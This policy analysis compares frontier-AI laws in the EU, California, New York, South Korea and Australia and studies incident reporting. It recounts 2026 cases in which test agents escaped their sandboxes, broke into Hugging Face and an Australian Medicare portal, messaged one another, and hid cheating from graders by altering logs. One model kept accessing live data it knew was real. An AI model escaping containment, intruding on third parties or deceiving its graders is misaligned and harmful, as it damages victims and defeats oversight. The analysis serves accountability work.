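Meta is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that has not signed the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other requirements would harm innovation.

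Refusing to sign may not save Meta much work. The Act does not define "alternative adequate means", so Meta has to devise its own way of proving that it complies and persuade the Commission to accept it. But it can leave out any part of the code that it thinks the Act does not require.

### Whether the code is too heavy or too loose

The burden is considerable. A developer with several frontier models has to maintain a framework, write and update reports, find outside evaluators, monitor its models after release, and give managers responsibility for risk. But the largest developers were already doing much of this, and smaller companies can write less detailed reports. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected more to other parts of the code. Meta's complaint about scope is harder to dismiss, because the code turns four short duties into dozens of pages of instructions,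 though "assess and mitigate" would mean little in practice without some detail.

Supporters of the Safety and Security chapter, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu, consider it the best framework of its kind in the world but acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

The opposite criticism is that developers have too much discretion, and the vague risk limits in their earlier frameworks support it. Bengio's objection to companies grading their own homework still partly applies to the code he helped write, because developers assess themselves before the AI Office checks the result.

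There are good reasons for some of this discretion. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, and the science of testing models is still immature. If the experts had written fixed limits on capabilities in July 2025, those limits might well be out of date by now.

The code's requirement that frameworks and evaluations be at least "state of the art" is meant to limit developers' discretion. The AI Office sees every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can identify the company with the loosest risk tiers and ask why it cannot match the others. That would push the most lax developers towards the standards of the strictest. It would help less if all of them loosened their frameworks together, because the AI Office would then have no stricter framework to compare them with.

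## Binding laws outside the EU

The AI Office can question an American developer's choices, but the people who made them and most of their records are in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Officials there can demand documents and ask a local court to enforce the demand, so home law is the strongest way to compel a developer.

### What a home court can reach

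California's investigation of OpenAI is an early example. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, subpoenaed the company for evidence on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the investigation revealed incidents that OpenAI's voluntary reports had left out.

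Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

If the judge grants the order, OpenAI cannot avoid it by withdrawing a product, because its offices and much of its staff would remain in the court's jurisdiction. An Australian court could issue a similar order but would have far less to seize if the company refused. California's courts would not normally enforce an Australian fine, because the state's statute on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines and other penalties.

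The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than S.B. 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The available remedies may be one reason for this choice. S.B. 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but has no provision for ordering a developer to change its practices. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but also lets a court order the company to stop the unlawful conduct.

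### California's S.B. 53

California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

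Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers have further duties:

- to write, publish and follow a safety framework
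- to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader and includes harm to fundamental rights.

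The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside evaluators. But the developer chooses the thresholds and may decide not to use outside evaluators. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in 2025, Google DeepMind would have had to explain its changes but could still have made them.

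Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and they apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Even for a company that barely qualifies as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The protections for whistleblowers may matter more than the fines. A developer may not punish employees whose job is to manage these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections do not cover reports to foreign regulators, so an employee who warned the Australian government would have to look for protection in other laws.

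*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the basic design of California's S.B. 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence and lets public bodies check it. The evidence can then inform stricter laws. This is a good argument for starting with a light law, but S.B. 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a model or question a developer's staff. Ziosi et al. accept that California needs a stronger system of independent evaluation.

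### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text published by the New York State Senate uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk almost word for word. The publication duties are also nearly the same, although New York requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail".

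New York's law differs mainly in who supervises developers. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, and large developers pay for it. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. This requirement is closer to registration than to a bank licence, because the act gives the office no grounds to refuse a developer. The office can charge a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, which is trivial for a company of this size.

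The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, and CSIS notes that it has no whistleblower protections.

New York's new office can also write rules without waiting for the legislature. It could require developers to send it their frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower rulemaking powers under S.B. 53, so New York's law may become the more demanding of the two.

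Illinois has enacted a third law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Its main advance on the California and New York laws is that it requires developers to use third-party evaluators. Legislators in both of those states had included a similar requirement in their bills but later removed it.

### California's plans for shutdowns and auditors

In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would need independent testing of their models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

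Newsom had vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS found in mid-2026 that such "kill switch" provisions had lost support and that none of the newer state bills it examined contained one. The new plan goes further than S.B. 1047 because the state, as well as the developer, could decide when to shut a model down.

Later in November, Newsom asked for action on the proposals within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators introduced a package on 7 December, the first day of the new session. The package's aims include emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

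California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also let state officials stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

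Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced another bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would set what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits". According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers could devote to self-improving AI and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Developers would also publish monthly reports showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify them. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

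These bills would give California the powers to check and correct that S.B. 53 lacks. They could also help people in other countries, because stopping a dangerous training run in San Francisco protects everyone the model might have harmed. But a quarterly cap would require a small emergency agency to judge how fast AI research is moving. Becker also said the cost of the independent evaluations was still unknown.

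None of this is law yet. Under California's constitution, neither house can normally act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members agree to waive the rule. Newsom's term ends in early January, so the next governor will probably decide whether to sign.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

The United States has no federal law that imposes comparable safety duties on frontier developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, but it has not become law. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

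Federal politicians have put more effort into pre-emption, which means overriding state law with federal law. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters then tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other state attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, and Congress left it out. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into whether it could override state AI laws.

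In a December 2025 executive order, Trump threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funding over their AI laws. The order could not cancel those laws, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. That concern is reasonable given the hundreds of AI bills states have introduced, but it is a weak objection to S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act, which share most of their definitions and duties. CSIS suggests using the state laws as a model for a federal one. S.B. 53 already allows for this in part, since the Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead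 of the state's.

S.B. 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exception could matter more as federal agencies do more classified testing, because a contract that required secrecy might excuse a developer from disclosing some information to the state.

If Congress pre-empted state AI laws without replacing them, people abroad would be worse off, because those laws contain the main binding safety duties in the developers' home country. A strong federal law would serve people abroad better than the state laws do, since the federal government can make agreements with other governments much more easily than a state can.

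### South Korea, Australia and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria for how advanced and risky they are. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

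A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of several thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. The representative submits the safety results, and the company is liable if the representative breaks the rules. Like the EU's authorised representative, the Korean representative gives officials someone in their own territory to question.

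The penalties are much weaker. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order, or for failing to appoint a representative, is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A large American developer will probably comply mainly because it wants good relations with the Korean government, since the fine is too small to matter much.

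Australia decided to legislate after the Medicare breach. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six mandatory duties for developers of the most sophisticated models, as Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports. They would have to:

- keep their models secure, both while building them and after release
- look for serious risks and keep them under control
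- let independent evaluators test their models
- tell the government quickly about major incidents
- make their safety and security frameworks public
- revise their practices when standards change

A new regulator would enforce the duties and impose penalties. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027, but it had published no bill, threshold or maximum fine when it made the announcement. It has also raised the possibility of a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

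Australia's plan is more ambitious than South Korea's act because it requires independent evaluation, but the regulator will still depend on foreign developers to hand over their models. A developer with substantial business in Australia would have good reason to cooperate, while one with few customers there might prefer to leave.

Britain's Labour government, elected in 2024, promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but there is no bill, and the government now wants international principles first. A British law could give UK AISI the legal right it lacks to test models, at least those on the British market, though a developer could still keep a model out of Britain.

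| Law or plan | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Reach over foreign firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53, in force | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report risks and incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No limit by location in the text, but a court needs a connection to California |
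| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | Assess and reduce risks; submit results | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Yes, if there are effects in Korea; some firms need a representative |
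| Australia's plan, no bill yet | "Most sophisticated" models; no threshold yet | Six duties, including independent evaluation | New regulator | Not set | Intended, but the terms are undecided |
| Britain, no bill | None | None | None | None | None |

### What state laws do for people abroad

Although S.B. 53 is a California law, it also protects people abroad. Its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on where the victims live, so a danger to 50 Australians counts as much as one to 50 Californians. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks is narrower in this respect. If a developer ignored a danger abroad that its framework required it to address, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could fine it.

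But Bonta would have to choose to bring the case. A foreign government cannot sue under S.B. 53, and the penalties do not compensate victims. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also so high that many serious harms, including the theft of a whole country's medical records, might not reach it. A foreign victim of those harms would have to rely on California's ordinary laws, as Bonta has done against OpenAI.

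Foreign authorities can read the frameworks and model reports that developers publish, but companies may remove trade secrets and details that affect security. Much of the most useful information goes to California and New York in confidence, and both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. The annual public reports, which start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, will contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, so another country may be unable to tell whether any of them affected it.

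California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments, so an Australian regulator would have to rely on the US federal government to pass a report on. New York's office may send incident reports and internal risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act doesn't define the phrase, which could arguably include a foreign regulator.

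Ziosi expects many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. California could help by adding foreign safety authorities to its list of recipients if they agree to keep the reports confidential. Bank supervisors already exchange information on similar terms.

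## Who is told when a model causes an incident

California can pass on only the reports it receives, and S.B. 53 requires developers to report very few kinds of incident. Between April and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least five outside organisations, including an Australian government agency. None of the main AI laws clearly required either company to report these break-ins to a government, and none required it to tell the victims.

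### What developers have to report

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
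- serious harm to property or the environment

The code of practice sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm and another for serious cybersecurity breaches. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

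California's list is much shorter. S.B. 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

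Only the deception category can apply before anyone has come to harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers just 72 hours, as CSIS notes, but it takes effect too late for any of the 2026 incidents.

| Rule or channel | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | May the recipient tell another country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Yes, if the EU has a confidentiality arrangement with that country's regulator |
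| California S.B. 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | The law names the US federal government but no foreign one |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Possibly, as one of the "other governmental entities" |
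| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | None | The other five members | No regular channel to any government |
| A developer's own disclosure | Whatever the developer chooses | None | Whoever the developer chooses | Usually, unless the recipient has promised secrecy |

The legal deadlines all depend on the developer noticing the incident, so a company can avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents. The EU code requires signatories to look, but the methods it suggests, such as following media reports and making it easy for users to report problems, are better suited to finding incidents among customers than those inside a developer's own tests.

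### Three incidents in 2026

All three incidents happened during the companies' testing or research, and the models ran without the usual safeguards of public versions. The dates below come mainly from the companies' disclosures and from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
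| Break-in | 11–13 July | April to July; no exact dates published | 19 June |
| Developer finds out | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 27 July for two; the third still not reached on 30 July | 10 September |
| Authorities learn of it | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; unknown whether OpenAI notified anyone | Unknown | Services Australia, the victim, on 10 September; the prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute about 19 September; unknown whether OpenAI notified US or EU authorities |
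| Public learns of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but agents running on them got out and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, to look for answers to the test.

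Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement, but did not name the agency. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

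On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and on 20 July its staff connected this to the attack. These dates come from a technical report OpenAI published later, and they fit the account in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, which cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was over.

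In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its systems before the two companies' teams made contact.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, told the software's maker about a flaw the next day, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

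OpenAI accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It probably had no duty to report them to a government, because no outsider was known to have suffered serious harm. If reporting rules had covered near misses, someone outside the company might have asked why the tests were resuming.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. It also found that agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of affected services directly but did not publish the dates. Its announcement mentions no report to any authority.

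### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

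Claude then attacked real organisations, mostly believing they were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about its own target.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed its own break-in. The earliest incidents dated from April, so for about three months neither the model's developer nor the victims knew about them. OpenAI's public disclosure probably did more to reveal them than any reporting law.

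Anthropic has not named the victims or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell which governments should have heard about the incidents. In one incident, harmful code that Claude put online ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that Anthropic counts among the three victims. Anthropic notified the service that hosted the code, but does not mention contacting the owners of the other systems or notifying any authority.

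Governments could read about the case in the OECD's public database of AI incidents. The entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Such a record helps people study incidents later, but it can't replace a direct warning to those affected.

### The Medicare portal

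OpenAI's agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data it reached there as "not particularly sensitive".

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published advice prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. At the time, the agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

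OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review that, according to Information Age, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, in an email that described a "security vulnerability". It sent the email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public.

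Researchers commonly use such addresses to report flaws, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had used a flaw to break in, which called for a message to someone senior. Services Australia's staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

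According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later, after speaking to Sam Altman. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was also unacceptable. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to members of parliament.

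The break-in became public 97 days after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least another 29 before it sent the email. The Australian government then spent 14 days investigating and preparing to go public. Faster reporting would have removed most of the 29 days, but shortening the first 54 would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better or Australia to monitor its portal better.

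Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the agent might have compromised three more government systems. It is still not known when the agencies that run them first heard from OpenAI.

### Which rules required a report

| | EU AI Act and code | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Duty to tell the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disputed; if the duty applied, to the AI Office by 25 July | Arguable; if the duty applied, to the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August | Not in force | None |
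| Anthropic's three incidents | Disputed; if the duty applied, to the AI Office by 29 July | Probably none | Not in force | None |
| Medicare portal | Probably none | Probably none | Not in force | None |

The Act exempts research and testing before release, so the main question in the EU is whether it covers models under test. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubt about whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the opposing view from people familiar with the Commission's inquiries, who think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

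The argument for a duty to report is strongest in the Hugging Face case. In its announcement, OpenAI contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already available. If so, OpenAI could hardly claim that Sol was still awaiting release, although it could reply that the test itself was research. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, but without exact dates it is hard to know which of them were on the European market at the time.

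The harm also has to be serious. The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that it was meant to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The Medicare breach exposed less, happened outside Europe and involved an internal model, so there is probably no EU duty to report it.

It is not known whether either company sent the AI Office a report. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, so any reports it already had evidently lacked that information.

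California's law has no exemption for internal models, so testing is less of an obstacle there. But its list of incidents is narrow. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category that might apply. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the system that graded them. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but these tests were meant to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply. Even then, the deception would count only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute.

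Anthropic has a simpler defence because Claude was mostly mistaken about where it was, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing its own goal or had deliberately tried to escape. In the Medicare case, the published facts show that an agent got around the portal's defences, but there is no evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

A break-in by a model during a developer's internal tests can fall outside both EU and California law. The EU defines an incident broadly enough to include a serious hack, but its law may not cover internal tests. California's law does cover them, but its definition of an incident leaves out most hacks.

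### Silence in the law and breach of a duty

A late or missing report is a breach only if a rule required the report. On the published facts, OpenAI probably broke no AI law by being slow to tell Australia, however reasonable Albanese's anger was. Australia's inquiry into possible criminal charges is separate, because breaking into a computer system may be an offence even if the company reports it promptly.

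The Hugging Face case is harder to judge because outsiders do not know whether OpenAI filed a report in California. S.B. 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so the public may be unable to tell whether a company complied. California's attorney general can find out whether OpenAI filed. His lawsuit over the attack may rely on older laws partly because it is doubtful that the attack was a critical safety incident.

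Ordinary data breach laws do not fill the gap either. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which works when that organisation discovers it. Services Australia and at least two of Anthropic's victims had not discovered theirs. Only the developer could give notice, and these laws do not usually treat the developer as responsible.

Australia's review of the Medicare incident recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the requirement would apply to "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That is much broader than California's definition and would clearly cover what happened to the portal.

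### Getting a warning to the right country

Even a clear duty to report the Medicare breach might have left Australia uninformed. If S.B. 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but neither that office nor the US federal government would have been obliged to tell Australia. The AI Office has a legal route for sharing confidential information with foreign regulators, but is not required to use it either.

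International rules on nuclear accidents address this problem. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation before the Soviet Union had told its neighbours about the accident. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires the government of the country where an accident happened to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if the accident may release radiation that matters for safety in another country.

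Aviation has a similar rule, but notice mostly goes in the opposite direction. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries of its registration, operator, design and manufacture, which can send representatives to join the investigation. This works because a crash is obvious where it happens. A break-in by an AI agent may be visible only to the developer, so the nuclear rule is the better precedent.

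In an AI version, the developer would report to its home authority, which would then have to warn the country where the harm occurred. The developer should also tell the victim directly, because a hacked hospital, for example, cannot wait for two governments to exchange messages. None of these notices would have to be made public immediately, which could help other attackers if the flaw is still open.

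A broader duty would bring in more reports, many of them minor. The more than 80 incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI would be manageable. Regulators could ask for a short notice first and a full report only where the harm might be serious. The bigger difficulty is political, because the main home government, the United States, has resisted binding rules for its own developers.

Host governments would also need to make sure they see reports promptly. The nuclear convention requires every country to name a contact point that is available at all hours. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

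## EU enforcement against developers based abroad

When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Commission could ask OpenAI about it but could not make the company answer. The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August, and it can now demand documents, test models, order changes and fine any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. By early December it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic but had taken no further action.

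### The Commission's powers in order

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer doesn't have to deal with 27 national regulators. A case may begin with the office's own concerns, a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts.

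| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It must state its purpose and legal basis |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The developer's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to fix its paperwork or reduce a systemic risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
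| Market restriction (Article 93) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission may hold talks with the developer before requiring anything. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

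The European Commission's formal power to test models is very broad. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to a model's source code, its parameters and the infrastructure that runs it, including everything the developer's own staff can access. The Commission can also tell the developer to stop logging what the testers do, whereas UK AISI could only suggest this.

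If the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can skip most of these steps and keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The Commission fines developers through formal proceedings. Opening proceedings does not establish that the developer broke the law, and the Commission can demand information or test a model without opening them. Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

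### How large a fine could be

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, so a fine of 3% would be about $390 million. By comparison, California's S.B. 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% is the larger sum above that level.

The Act refers to turnover in "the preceding financial year". In EU competition cases, that means the year before the decision. If the same rule applies here, the ceiling for a fine in 2027 would depend on OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Because the company has grown so fast, that ceiling would be much higher than one based on an earlier year.

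Actual fines may be far below the ceiling. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law for large technology companies. The fine was about 0.15% of Apple's turnover in the previous year, while the law allows up to 10%.

The Commission can also fine a developer for obstructing an investigation, whatever it concludes about the developer's models. Obstruction covers giving wrong or misleading answers and refusing access for an evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing an information request is an offence in itself. In practice, the Commission would send a second request before acting on a refusal, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

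### The first requests

Some reports date the requests to August and others to October, probably because the Commission asked twice.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. She did not name the recipients, but said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

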